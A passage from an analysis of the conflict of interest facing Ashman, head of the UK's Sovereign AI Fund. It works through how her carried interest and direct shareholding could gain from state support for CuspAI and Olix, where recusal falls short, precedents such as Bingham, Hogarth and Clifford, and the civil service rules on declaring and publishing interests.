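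She will probably have to wait a long time for any money. PitchGrade assumes a fund life of ten years, so a fund that started in 2024 would run until about 2034. The managers get nothing until the fund sells its shares, usually when another company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock exchange. Some funds never make enough for the managers to receive anything.

This delay makes it implausible that Ashman could profit quickly from a decision the Sovereign AI Fund took this summer. It also means the conflict could last as long as she holds the job.

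### The investment she made herself

Ashman's direct investment in a third company works differently, because a direct investor keeps the whole gain before tax. She does not have to repay outside investors first, and losses elsewhere in a portfolio do not reduce her gain. If an investor buys £25,000 of shares and their value rises tenfold, she makes £225,000 before tax. A partner with a tenth of a 20 per cent carried interest would make the same amount only if the venture fund earned an extra £11.25 million.

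A modest direct holding can therefore give an official more reason to favour a company than a share in the profits on a much bigger holding. A shareholder can also lose what she put in if the company struggles, which gives her a reason to want the state to rescue it. Carried interest mostly rewards large successes, and a partner whose fund does badly receives none but does not have to pay for the losses.

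A direct holding is simple to value. Its value is the number of shares multiplied by the share price in the latest funding round, adjusted if later investors have a prior claim on the proceeds.

### Why new money does not by itself make earlier investors richer

When the state puts millions into a company, the money goes to the company, not to its earlier investors. In CuspAI's July round, for example, the $2.6 billion valuation included the $450 million of new money, according to a Financial Times report from June cited in New Market Pitch's *Is CuspAI really worth $2.6B?*, so investors were valuing the existing company at $2.15 billion.

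Suppose a venture fund owned 5 per cent of CuspAI before the round and bought no new shares:

- Before the round, its stake was worth 5 per cent of $2.15 billion, or $107.5 million.
- The new shares made up $450 million of $2.6 billion, about 17.3 per cent of the enlarged company. The venture fund's share fell from 5 per cent to 5 × 2,150 ÷ 2,600, or about 4.13 per cent.
- After the round, its stake was worth 4.13 per cent of $2.6 billion, which is still $107.5 million.

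The venture fund owns a smaller share of a company with more cash. Earlier investors gain when the share price rises, and CuspAI's had risen a lot. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a valuation of $520 million, citing one person familiar with the deal. If that was the value after the September round, a 5 per cent stake was then worth $26 million. Ten months later it was worth $107.5 million, a paper gain of $81.5 million. If the venture fund had already repaid its investors, the managers' 20 per cent of that gain would be $16.3 million, and one partner's tenth of the managers' share would be about $1.6 million.

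The state probably did little to produce that increase. Sovereign AI tells founders on its home page that it matches the terms of private investors, so it normally accepts a price that others have negotiated. Kleiner Perkins and NEA led the CuspAI round, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised them. NEA had also co-led the 2025 round, so it already owned shares and could report a gain on them if the valuation rose. But Bezos Expeditions, Lux Capital and AMD Ventures were new investors, with no existing shares that would gain from a higher valuation.

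The timing also suggests that the private investors set the price. The Financial Times published the $2.6 billion figure on 17 June, about a month before the government announced its investment. Officials may have been in talks with CuspAI by then, but the government was a minor participant, and minor participants seldom set the price.

### How public support can raise a company's value

An extra investor can still push up the price a little, because a company with more offers than it needs can ask for better terms. But if the state put in its usual maximum of £10 million, about 3 per cent of CuspAI's round, it bought only about half a per cent of the company. Latham & Watkins name 17 investors in that round, so it would be surprising if CuspAI had needed the state's money to get its price.

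State money matters far more to a company that cannot raise money elsewhere. If a start-up has three months' cash left and no private offers, and £5 million from the state keeps it in business, a venture fund's 15 per cent stake could go from nearly worthless to being worth millions. Neither CuspAI nor Olix was anywhere near this position. But LocalGlobe specialises in very young companies, and the Sovereign AI Fund could easily supply most of the money in one of their funding rounds.

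The government's backing can also persuade other investors that a company is good. With Olix, private investors seem mostly to have influenced the government instead. When Sovereign AI announced its investment in August, it cited the confidence that "some of the world's leading technology investors" had already placed in the company. Private investors would not have learned much about Olix's chips from the government's agreement, but they might have learned that the government wanted Olix to succeed and could become a customer.

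Free time on a state supercomputer benefits shareholders more directly than a share purchase, because existing shareholders usually give up nothing for it, whereas the state receives part of the company when it buys shares. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the fund's maximum of a million hours would save a company $2 million. That is a small sum for CuspAI but a large one for a start-up with five employees.

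Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists further help of this kind. The fund's portfolio companies can reclaim visa costs once the state has completed its investment, and companies can apply for research money to build datasets and automated laboratories. An automated laboratory would be useful to a company like CuspAI. Sovereign AI did not say in either investment announcement that CuspAI or Olix would receive any of these benefits.

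### Government contracts

The largest sums are in government contracts. Sovereign AI runs a scheme under which public bodies pay start-ups to develop AI products for them, partly to help the companies "validate their technology in real-world settings". The scheme first offered up to £100 million. The total has since risen to £180 million, and the first contracts went to Doubleword and Arondite (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). The companies keep the intellectual property, so their shareholders benefit from any later sales of products that taxpayers helped to fund.

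Olix has since won a bigger public order under a different programme. In June, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* set out a plan to spend £150 million on new inference chips and named Olix among the British companies already leading in AI hardware. In early December, the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to Olix, Fractile and Lumai, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026).

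If the three companies split the money equally, which is only an assumption, Olix would receive about £49 million, almost five times the fund's usual maximum investment. Daws (2026) reported in *UK backs three AI chip firms with major contracts* that the state will buy the hardware before its wider release. Olix plans to deliver its first chip to launch customers only by the second half of 2027, according to UKTN (2026). A committed buyer is very valuable to a company with an unproven product. However, Olix still has to build chips that meet the agreed specification, which will use up much of the money.

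This order could raise Olix's value, and so the value of Ashman's carried interest, by more than the Sovereign AI Fund's investment did, even if she had nothing to do with either decision. The purchase was not one of the fund's investments, the government announced the programme before the fund bought shares in Olix, and there is no public evidence that Ashman had any part in choosing the suppliers.

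### How much would reach one partner

Leaving aside catch-up clauses, a partner on those terms would receive at most 2 per cent of any extra profit (a tenth of 20 per cent), or $200,000 from each extra $10 million. The partner would receive nothing if the venture fund had not yet repaid its investors. For comparison, Holloway puts the average venture partner's total pay in 2017, including carried interest, at $634,000.

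The table applies this to the invented stake in CuspAI, worth $107.5 million after the July round. It assumes that the venture fund has already repaid its investors and that later rounds do not shrink its share.

| Change in CuspAI's value | Extra profit for the venture fund | Managers' 20 per cent | One partner's tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 per cent | $1.1 million | $215,000 | $21,500 |
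| Rises by 10 per cent | $10.8 million | $2.15 million | $215,000 |
| Doubles | $107.5 million | $21.5 million | $2.15 million |
| Grows tenfold | $967.5 million | $193.5 million | $19.35 million |

A defender of the government could cite the first row to argue that the state's part in these deals was too small to matter. This is fairly convincing for the share purchases themselves. If the state's presence added 1 per cent to CuspAI's price, which seems generous, the partner in the example would gain $21,500, perhaps in 2034. It is hard to believe that a well-known investor would risk her reputation for that. Olix's own lawyers left the state out of their list of investors, which suggests they did not regard it as an important part of the round.

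But this argument leaves out computing time and contracts, which can be worth more to a company than the investment. It also fails for small start-ups, where the state's money could make up most of a funding round. And venture funds make most of their profits from a few very large successes. If public support raised the chance of a tenfold increase by one percentage point, the expected gain to the partner in the example would be about $190,000. Nobody can rule out such a small change in a young company's prospects, because it is impossible to measure.

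The opposite argument is that any personal stake matters, however small. This makes some sense as a rule for what officials should declare, because people are poor judges of whether their own interests influence them. A former partner may also care about her old firm's success for non-financial reasons, since some of the companies it invested in are part of her professional record.

Taken literally, however, the rule treats £100 of shares like £10 million of them. Most people with a pension indirectly own small pieces of companies that sell to the government, and hardly anyone thinks this disqualifies them from public office. A larger interest is more tempting, so the department should do more about it. The critics have a stronger argument when they say nobody has shown that Ashman's interest is small. Carta notes that carried interest typically has no upper limit, and the last row of the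 table shows the kind of outcome venture investors hope for.

Once the state has bought its shares, Ashman and the taxpayer both gain if CuspAI and Olix do well. Before then, the state should want a low price and the earlier investors a high one. Ashman's and the taxpayer's interests also diverge over how the state uses its other resources. If a rival chip company would make better use of a million GPU hours, the taxpayer is better off if the rival gets them, but anyone with a share in Olix's profits may not be.

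### Buying in the same round

Latham & Watkins lists Phoenix Court among the existing investors that joined CuspAI's July round, which supports The Nerve's account of that deal. The state and Ashman's former firm therefore invested in both companies at the same time.

A higher valuation benefits investors who already hold shares at the expense of those buying new ones. Suppose the venture fund with 5 per cent of CuspAI had also bought 5 per cent of the new shares. It would have paid $22.5 million and would still own 5 per cent, whatever the valuation. If it had bought less than that, it would have gained from a higher price, and if it had bought more, it would have gained from a lower one.

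Ashman's financial interest depends on which of Phoenix Court's funds bought the new shares. If LocalGlobe's seed fund held the old shares and Latitude's growth fund bought the new ones, someone with carried interest only in the seed fund would prefer a high price, while someone with carried interest only in the growth fund would prefer a low one. She may have carried interest in both. If Phoenix Court bought the new shares through a fund it raised after she left, she probably has no claim on the profits from them.

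One mildly reassuring aspect of the joint purchases is that Phoenix Court, which knew both companies well, put in more of its investors' money instead of leaving the state to take over the risk. This does not prove that the price was fair, because existing investors sometimes pay a high price to protect a valuation they have already reported. Invest-NL, which the Dutch state owns, also joined the CuspAI round, presumably for reasons unrelated to Ashman.

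Public descriptions of both rounds indicate that the money went to the companies, and Phoenix Court was adding to its investment. The deals would look worse if the state had bought existing shares from earlier investors, because those investors would have received public money as cash, which could have brought forward a payment of carried interest. One of Phoenix Court's funds could in principle have sold shares while another bought them, but there is no sign that this happened.

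This means Phoenix Court now has more money at stake in both companies, and the same question will come up again whenever CuspAI or Olix raises another round and the state has to decide whether to invest more. None of this suggests that the two investors coordinated.

### Which documents would settle the size of her interest

Sovereign AI gives no amounts or percentages in its public statement about Ashman's conflicts. Several ordinary business records would allow someone to replace the invented figures above with real ones:

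- **The partnership agreements** for the vehicles that hold CuspAI and Olix would give the managers' percentage, any hurdle and the method of calculating gains, which Cooley lists among the main terms to settle. They would also show whether a vehicle was set up for one company or for many.
- **Ashman's own agreements with Phoenix Court** would give her share of the carried interest, how much of it had vested and what she kept when she left.
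- **Phoenix Court's latest reports to its investors** would show whether each venture fund has repaid them, or is likely to, and how much of its value comes from CuspAI and Olix.
- **The two companies' shareholder records**, some of which are already public at Companies House, would help to show what percentage each vehicle owns.
- **The state's investment agreements** would show how much it paid, whether it bought only new shares, and whether it promised any other support.
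- **The record of her direct investment** would show the number and type of shares she owns.

Her agreements with Phoenix Court matter most, because outsiders can estimate nearly everything else from company filings and normal industry terms. The figures in the last column of the table would fall to a twentieth if her share of the carried interest were half a per cent, and triple if it were 30 per cent. The department may already know her share, since the permanent secretary would have found it difficult to judge what safeguards were needed without a rough idea of how much money was involved.

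## Whether recusal can work for the head of a fund

Whatever Ashman's interests turn out to be worth, recusal is the only safeguard the government has described, and Narayan did not tell Parliament which stages of the fund's work it covers. If it covers only the final vote on an investment, it is easy to operate but fairly weak, because much of what helps or harms a start-up happens before the vote or long after it. Extending it to everything the fund does that could affect a company would make it much stronger, but Ashman would then have to keep out of a large part of her job running the fund.

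The Sovereign AI Fund does not appear to have published its committee's rules. British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital Limited Direct Investment Committee* sets out the terms of reference for a committee that also buys shares in British technology companies for the state. These terms, which the bank's board approved in May 2023, do not bind the Sovereign AI Fund, but they are a useful comparison.

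### One investment from first contact to sale

Suppose a young British chip company wants money from the fund, and LocalGlobe already owns 15 per cent of the company through a vehicle in which Ashman holds carried interest.

The conflict begins when someone at the fund first thinks of the company. When Sovereign AI announced Ashman's appointment, it described her work as "identifying high-potential founders", which she could not do for this company. She would have to avoid suggesting the company or introducing its founders, and if one of them wrote to her as an old acquaintance, she would have to forward the message to a colleague without comment.

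Ashman would also need to know that she had a conflict. Phoenix Court's portfolio is large, and a venture fund that started in 2024 may still be adding to it. Depending on her terms, she could have a claim on the profits of a company that LocalGlobe backed after she left. The bank's committee deals with this by sending its outside members a list of possible investments before any papers go out. They must declare in writing any conflict with a company on the list, including an indirect interest through a fund.

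Next, the fund's staff check whether the chips work, whether the founders are reliable and how much cash is left. Ashman may already know some of the answers from LocalGlobe. Telling her staff would influence the check and might break a confidence, but if she keeps quiet, the state could invest in a company whose weaknesses the head of the fund knows about. At the bank, the secretariat uses declared conflicts to decide who attends, and only those members receive the investment paper. In a small team that discusses possible investments every day, someone would also have to keep the company out of ordinary conversation.

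Then the two sides agree a price. If the state puts in £5 million and values the existing company at £10 million, LocalGlobe's share falls to 10 per cent, worth £1.5 million. If the state accepts a valuation of £20 million, LocalGlobe keeps 12 per cent, worth £3 million on paper. Ashman would have to stay out of the negotiation and out of setting the state's negotiating limit. This matters less in rounds like CuspAI's and Olix's, where private investors probably set the price.

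Recusal suits the committee vote best, because a vote has a date, a list of people present and a result. At the British Business Bank, a member with a conflict does not count towards the vote or the quorum (the minimum number who must take part). The other members can waive this rule only by a majority that includes the chief executive, with the chief risk officer's agreement and after considering the views of the bank's top lawyer. The quorum is six, four of them from outside, so one recusal does not leave the decision to a couple of colleagues. *BPC Direct IC Terms of Reference* (2024), a later version of the bank's rules, keeps the exclusion.

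If the company then asks for computing time, the fund has to compare it with other applicants, who want far more than the fund could easily supply. Ashman could leave the room while her colleagues discussed the LocalGlobe company and still help it by marking down the other applicants. To avoid this, she would have to stay out of the whole allocation round. Narayan said the committee makes "individual investment and funding decisions", and it is unclear whether awarding free computing time counts as either.

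Two years later the company may be running out of cash. The state is now a shareholder, so a failure would embarrass the fund, and Ashman would also lose any hope of a profit. Her professional and private interests would both favour a rescue, so it would be hard to tell which was behind her advice. At the bank, material changes to a deal go back to the committee, but two senior executives can together approve smaller ones. If Ashman's recusal covered only committee business, it would not apply to those smaller changes.

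Ashman's interest and the state's could clash most directly over a sale of CuspAI or Olix. If a large American firm made an offer, a sale could turn carried interest into cash, while a fund that exists to build up British companies might prefer to keep its shares. The bank counts selling shares as an investment decision, so its conflict rules apply then too. A sale may be years away, and Ashman may have left the fund by then. If she has not, the arrangements she agreed with the permanent secretary in the spring would have to cover it.

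### What standing aside cannot reach

When Ashman leaves a discussion, the people who work for her stay in it. The investment team has only two members besides her and Wise, so a deal she has recused herself from probably falls to Kant or Bushby, who presumably answer to her on everything else. There is no evidence that either has done her a favour, but staff can usually guess what their boss would like without being told. They might also turn down a good Phoenix Court company to avoid bad press.

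The bank partly addresses this by having its chief risk officer, chief finance officer and general counsel, or their delegates, attend every committee meeting and comment on each proposal beforehand. If one of them dissents, the chair must refer the decision to the board. None of the three works for the head of the investment team, so they can object at less risk to their careers. Narayan did not mention anyone with a similar role at the Sovereign AI Fund, though British Technology Investments (BTI) may provide someone.

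Recusal also works poorly for strategy. Sovereign AI's home page lists five priority fields, starting with computing and infrastructure. The fund was investing in that field, through Callosum, before Ashman arrived, so she did not set that priority. But she is now in charge of investment strategy, and a decision to put more money into chips would help Olix even if nobody mentioned the company. She can hardly recuse herself from strategy, since it is a large part of her job.

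A sensible rule has to tolerate some decisions that benefit Olix, because a shift towards chips would help many other companies too. The government used a workable test for Clifford, the former chair of the research agency ARIA. McDonald told Onwurah that Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic "a disproportionate benefit". Under that test, Ashman could choose chips as a priority but could not help write a funding call that only Olix was likely to win.

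Rivals are a harder problem. The bank's definition of a conflict includes any company that could reasonably be considered to be in the same business as one in which a committee member has an interest. Olix and Fractile both design AI chips, so by this definition an interest in Olix's profits would give Ashman a conflict over Fractile, which the fund backed in November. Her financial interest alone would have favoured turning Fractile down. It is mildly reassuring that the fund invested anyway, but nobody outside government knows whether she took part in the decision.

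If the department applied this definition across Phoenix Court's whole portfolio, Ashman might have some conflict over a large share of Britain's AI start-ups. Somebody would have to waive the minor conflicts, or she could do little of the fund's work. The department could reasonably choose a narrower rule, but it would have to accept that she might sometimes decide whether to fund a competitor of a company whose success could make her money.

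### Who chairs the committee without her

No public source identifies who runs the Investment Committee when Ashman stands aside. Sovereign AI still doesn't name anyone on its page about her conflicts, now dated August 2026.

Wise could stand in, since he chairs the fund, but he is also a partner at a venture firm that invests in similar companies and could have conflicts of his own. Kant knows the deals, but she would be chairing a decision about her manager's former firm, possibly on a proposal she had put forward herself. A director of BTI looks like the best choice, because the committee gets its authority from BTI's board and a director would not report to Ashman.

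The bank's rules are less useful for the head of a fund. The chief executive of British Patient Capital chairs the bank's committee and can hand that role to one of three people. Two of them run other parts of the banking group, but the third is the managing director of direct investments, whose team prepares the proposals. The duty to check the list of upcoming deals also falls on the outside members, and a waiver needs the chief executive's support. The rules seem to be written mainly for conflicts among outside experts. At the Sovereign AI Fund, the person with the known conflict is in charge, so the fund could not simply copy them.

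### The alternatives and what they cost

Divestment would remove the financial conflict most completely. Ashman could sell the shares she bought herself if the company's rules allow it and she can find a buyer. Carried interest is much harder to sell, because it is a private claim on uncertain profits and the firm may have to consent. For example, a claim with a one in four chance of paying £2 million in 2034 would pay £500,000 on average, but a buyer who wants a return of 20 per cent a year for eight years would offer only about £116,000 today. The most likely buyer is Phoenix Court, in which case the head of a state fund would be negotiating a personal payment with a firm whose companies want the state's money. An independent valuer could set the price instead. The state would also lose out if good candidates refused the job on these terms.

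Under a cap, Ashman would keep what her interest was worth when she took the job and give up any later increase. In the earlier example of a 5 per cent stake in CuspAI, one partner gained about $1.6 million on paper between the rounds of September 2025 and July 2026. A cap based on the September price would remove that gain. But investors may well have been discussing the July price when Ashman was appointed in May, and a valuer who knew about those talks would set a much higher cap. It is also unclear how to value a claim on a venture fund that has not yet repaid its investors. The claim might be worth nothing if the fund had to pay out on the valuation date, even though a buyer would pay something for it.

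A cap would also leave Ashman with a reason to want the state to rescue CuspAI, because she would no longer gain from a rise in its value but would still lose money if it failed. Phoenix Court could remove that reason by promising her a fixed sum whatever happened to its companies.

She could give all her gains to charity, which would need no valuation. She would bear the whole cost, and the promise would have to be binding, since the money might not arrive until the 2030s. It would be better if someone else chose the charity, because a large gift can bring the donor influence and credit. She might still want her old firm to do well for other reasons, which no financial remedy can change.

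A blind trust would achieve very little. Blind trusts work for listed shares because the trustee can sell them and buy others without telling the owner, who eventually no longer knows what she owns. Ashman already knows that Phoenix Court backed CuspAI and Olix, and a trustee could not easily swap her carried interest for something else.

An outside decision-maker could decide every case involving Phoenix Court. This would need few new procedures, because the BTI board can already decide exceptional cases. The bank sends "novel or contentious" investments to a board whatever their size. Decisions would be slower, which matters to a fund that advertises its speed, and the board's directors may know less about AI start-ups than Ashman does. They would also rely on papers from her staff, unless someone outside her team handled the company from the start.

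The government could also change her role, for example by making her an adviser while someone else ran the investments. That would reduce her influence over Phoenix Court's companies more than any form of recusal. But the fund would have to recruit again, and a replacement from venture capital would probably have different conflicts.

Her direct investment looks like the easiest problem to solve. It is one holding in one company, so she could sell it or give up the gains at no cost to the fund and without Phoenix Court's help. Capping her carried interest and using an outside decision-maker would address most of the other objections without forcing her out, though valuing the carried interest would take some work.

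### Bingham and Hogarth

Two other venture investors have run public bodies close to their own industries without giving up their firms. Kate Bingham, a managing partner at the life sciences investor SV Health Investors, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Covid vaccines for Britain in 2020. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham recalled that the civil servants who started the taskforce had little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, first set up a board of outside experts to advise them every two weeks. The government then also appointed Bingham to chair the taskforce, which suggests it wanted more than advice.

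Before confirming Bingham's appointment, officials examined all her activities in companies. A health department official carried out the review, although the taskforce belonged to the business department, and the Cabinet Office signed off the review. Bingham set the strategy and built the team, but a committee of ministers made the large spending decisions and civil servants made the smaller ones.

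By December 2020 the government had signed contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, more than four times the size of the Sovereign AI Fund, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said that the government had "worked quickly and effectively" to secure them. His praise was for the buying of vaccines and is not evidence that the conflict safeguards worked. A parliamentary committee questioned Bingham and the business department's permanent secretary at the same hearing, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

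Bingham could steer the taskforce towards a company, but she could not approve a large contract. Ashman can steer the fund and also chairs the committee that approves its deals. Ministers also want to avoid any suspicion of picking companies for political reasons, which gave them a reason to stay out of the fund's choices that did not apply in the pandemic. The government could still separate the two roles, as it did for the taskforce, by giving the final decision to officials or directors who do not work for Ashman.

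Ian Hogarth's case is closer to hers in subject. He was a general partner at the venture firm Plural when he became chair of the government's AI taskforce in June 2023. He stayed until December 2025, by which time the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI models, and Hogarth owned shares in companies whose products or business fell within its work.

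The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty, although officials considered Faculty outside the institute's scope. He sold them at their value when he became chair, so he gained nothing from later increases. This may have cost him a lot, depending on when he sold, because Anthropic's value has risen enormously. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from them. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests.

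In Hogarth's case, recusal therefore supplemented the removal of interests. The department first removed the interests closest to his work, and he then recused himself where others remained. He served for two and a half years on these terms, which is some evidence that they were workable, though it does not prove that every recusal happened as planned.

Hogarth gave up direct shareholdings, which are easier to sell than carried interest. At Plural, he stood aside from decisions on companies within the institute's scope and agreed to have no direct economic interest in them, except where he was only a "minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle". The department could argue that a similar exception covers Ashman, who no longer manages Phoenix Court's funds. But carried interest is a reward for managing a fund, so it would be hard to call it a passive investment. Her own investment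 in the third company looks much more like the shares Hogarth sold.

The institute also did not buy shares in companies, but the Sovereign AI Fund exists to do so. The fund's decisions affect the value of start-ups more directly, which is a reason to ask at least as much of its head.

### Clifford

Matt Clifford's case is the best recent test of relying mainly on recusal, and the arrangement lasted less than a week after it became public. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America and would remain chair of ARIA, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. ARIA spends public money on ambitious research, much of which involves AI. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said the two jobs would not conflict.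 Onwurah disagreed in a letter to Narayan of 4 September, which the House of Commons published. She called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards the government had put in place.

Officials had known about the job since 31 July. McDonald told Onwurah that they had assessed the conflict and agreed terms with the interim permanent secretary in August. Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not let the company profit from information he obtained at ARIA. On 6 September he decided to resign, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

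*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked Clifford to stay until 6 November. For those two months, the department barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and widened his recusal to cover discussions and decisions about the AI sector that might favour Anthropic. ARIA also had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

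Onwurah had also asked whether a conflict could ever be too large for recusal. McDonald did not answer directly. His account suggests that officials did not think this one was, since they had approved the arrangement and Clifford himself ended it. But they evidently thought the arrangement could be improved, because they added stricter terms for someone who was about to leave. McDonald also asked officials to consider how the department could manage conflicts better. Since the same department handled The Nerve's request about Ashman, its review could affect her arrangements too.

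Clifford's conflict was worse than Ashman's in one respect, because he had just taken a job with a company active in ARIA's field, while she had left Phoenix Court before joining the fund. But he chaired a board and left the daily running of ARIA to a chief executive. Ashman runs the fund herself, and her interests extend to many companies. A two-month ban on deals with Anthropic did ARIA little harm, but a ban on deals with Phoenix Court's companies could last for years and would harm the Sovereign AI Fund far more.

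An honest arrangement can still collapse if outsiders learn about the conflict before they learn about the safeguards. Nobody showed that Clifford had misused his position or that the August terms had failed in practice. But the terms did not persuade the chair of the parliamentary committee that scrutinises ARIA, and Clifford resigned two days after she wrote.

### Canada's clean-technology foundation

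Sustainable Development Technology Canada was a federal foundation that funded young clean-technology companies. In June 2024 Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported 90 cases in which the foundation had not followed its own conflict-of-interest policies, connected to funding decisions worth nearly C$76 million. Hogan also found that the foundation had awarded C$59 million to ten ineligible projects. The government announced it would move the foundation's programmes to the National Research Council.

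All staff at the foundation received a monthly list of the companies it was funding and had to declare any real or perceived conflict, according to testimony on openparliament.ca (2024). The British Business Bank uses a similar list, but of upcoming investments. A list of companies already funded comes too late to keep someone out of the original decision, although it can help with later ones. Declaring a conflict also helps only if somebody then makes sure that the person stays out of the decision.

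The comparison with Ashman has limits. The Canadian foundation gave grants to hundreds of companies over many years, and an outside auditor found a pattern of breaches. The Sovereign AI Fund had bought shares in only five companies by early August, and there is no evidence that it broke its rules on any of them. Both organisations have given written assurances that they manage conflicts. The auditor checked the foundation's assurance against its records and found that it was often untrue.

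Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and they are probably unrepresentative because conflicts that recusal handles quietly seldom become news. Still, the two British arrangements that lasted both relied on more than recusal. Bingham did not have the final say over large contracts, and Hogarth sold the shares closest to his work. The public evidence suggests that Ashman has neither protection. She chairs the committee that approves the deals, and she appears to have still held her interests in November, according to The Nerve's documents.

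### Which records would settle it

The committee's minutes for CuspAI and Olix should show who attended, who chaired and who voted. If Ashman was absent and someone from outside her team chaired, the government could fairly say that recusal worked at that stage. The minutes would not cover the earlier weeks, when staff met the founders, checked the companies and discussed terms.

For that, the department would need a recusal log listing when Ashman declared each interest, when a colleague took over, which papers she could still see and any exceptions. The fund may have been talking to both companies before she arrived in May. If so, their entries should begin on her first day. If they begin in the week of the vote, she could have influenced almost every stage before it. The presence or absence of an entry for Fractile would indicate whether the department treats rivals as a conflict.

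Officials already have precedents for such a log. They asked ARIA for something similar every fortnight in the autumn, and the British Business Bank's secretariat records each declaration and promptly tells the chief executive and the chief risk officer. The committee's monthly reports to the BTI board might already contain some of this information.

A log's accuracy depends on the person keeping it, so someone would have to check it against calendars, document access records and Ashman's messages to founders and former colleagues. Journalists are unlikely to obtain this material, but the National Audit Office could examine it in private and report whether she had stayed out of the two deals, without publishing anything about her finances.

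## What the rules require and what has been made public

The minutes and recusal records that could settle the argument about Ashman's role are not public, and the civil service rules do not require the department to publish them. Much of the dispute over disclosure arises because the rules require an official in her position to tell her department a great deal about her private interests, but require the department to make very little of it public.

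### What Ashman had to declare

The Civil Service Code, which forms part of every civil servant's contract, requires officials to put their public duties above their personal interests. They must not use their position to further those interests or let "the prospect of personal gain" influence them.

The Civil Service Management Code (2016) is more specific. Civil servants may own shares, but they must take no part in "any decision which could affect the value of their private investments". They must declare business interests and shareholdings that their official position would allow them to further, including any they know their spouse or children hold. If the department then tells them to sell, they must comply. The 2016 text is still current. A January 2026 update to the code's Civil Service web page changed only the summary.

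Read literally, the rule on investments covers committee votes, funding for rivals and awards of computing time. It clearly applies to the investment Ashman made herself. Whether carried interest counts as a "private investment" is less clear, because it is a share of the profit on other people's money. But she could further that interest through her job, so she had to declare it whether or not the rule on investments covers it.

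The Cabinet Office's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, last updated in November 2024, requires successful candidates to declare any relevant interests before the department makes a job offer, and to declare new ones whenever they arise. Senior civil servants also confirm once a year that their declarations are up to date. The categories include financial interests, private shareholdings, close family relationships and previous jobs. Officials have to judge what might be relevant, and the Cabinet Office advises them to err on the side of caution. Anyone who leaves out a relevant interest could face disciplinary action.

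The department should therefore have received a declaration from Ashman before it offered her the job in the spring. The declaration should have covered her carried interest, her decade at Phoenix Court and, if she already owned the shares, her direct investment in the third company.

### Who decides on the safeguards

An official normally declares an interest to their line manager, who decides whether it matters and what to do about it. The Cabinet Office recommends that a second colleague check the decision. Difficult cases go to more senior officials, and the permanent secretary is ultimately accountable for all of them. According to Narayan, Ashman's case went to the permanent secretary, so officials evidently did not treat it as routine.

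Under the guidance, a conflict is actual if an official has an interest now that could impair her judgement, potential if the interest might do so in future, and perceived if a reasonable person could think it did. Departments must remove actual conflicts but may let potential and perceived ones continue under safeguards such as closer monitoring. An actual conflict requires only a risk of bias, so a claim on CuspAI's profits seems to be one when the fund is deciding whether to invest in the company.

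The Cabinet Office guidance helps the government's case because it lists recusal as one way to remove an actual conflict, alongside divestment, a change of responsibilities and giving up a role. The department therefore did not break the guidance simply by letting Ashman keep her interests, but it would have done so if she had kept real influence over decisions on those companies, because the conflict would then have remained.

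The decision-maker should also consider how the decision would look to a member of the public and how the department would explain it to a judge. The department must document its reasons, so there should be a written account of why it thought recusal was enough for Ashman.

The Treasury is stricter with accounting officers, the officials who answer personally to Parliament for an organisation's spending. Its handbook on public spending, *Managing Public Money*, suggests that an accounting officer with a minor conflict should let someone else decide. It suggests resignation for "serious and lasting conflicts". The Treasury revised the handbook in April 2026, but govukdiff's *Managing public money* (2026), a log of changes to government web pages, records no change to this part.

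Ashman does not appear to be an accounting officer, so these rules do not bind her. Critics could still reasonably cite them, since the Treasury treats standing aside as a remedy for minor conflicts and she has considerable power over public money. The handbook also makes accounting officers responsible for having systems to manage their staff's conflicts of interest.

For the Sovereign AI Fund, that responsibility involves both the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and British Technology Investments (BTI). In the *DSIT accounting officer system statement 2025* (2025), Sarah Munby, then the department's permanent secretary, gave BTI as an example of a small public body that receives "minimal funding". Nine months later the government launched the £500 million fund, which invests through BTI. BTI may have strengthened its procedures since then, but there is no public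 evidence either way.

### What the department has to publish

The Cabinet Office requires much less publication than declaration, and the amount depends on the official's position:

- For the permanent secretary and any other senior civil servants on the department's board, the department must publish their relevant interests at least once a year.
- For other senior civil servants, it must publish only their paid outside employment. The entry gives the official's name and job, the outside employer and the role there.
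- For more junior staff, it does not have to publish individual interests at all.

According to the guidance's list of common questions, departments do not need to publish all senior civil servants' declarations. The Cabinet Office's register for its staff, *SCS Declaration of Paid Outside Employment*, therefore covers only paid outside work.

Given its responsibilities, Ashman's post is probably in the Senior Civil Service. Nothing in Narayan's answers indicates that Ashman sits on the departmental board, so her interests would not have to appear under the first rule. The remaining rule covers paid outside employment. The Cabinet Office interprets payment broadly enough to include bonuses and share options, which carried interest resembles. But the rule covers second jobs that officials hold while they work for the government, and Ashman left Phoenix Court about three months before her appointment.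 Her carried interest is a reward for that earlier work, and her direct investment is not employment.

On the most natural reading of the rules, the department did not have to publish any of the interests The Nerve reported. That would change if she still did paid work for Phoenix Court, but there is no sign that she does.

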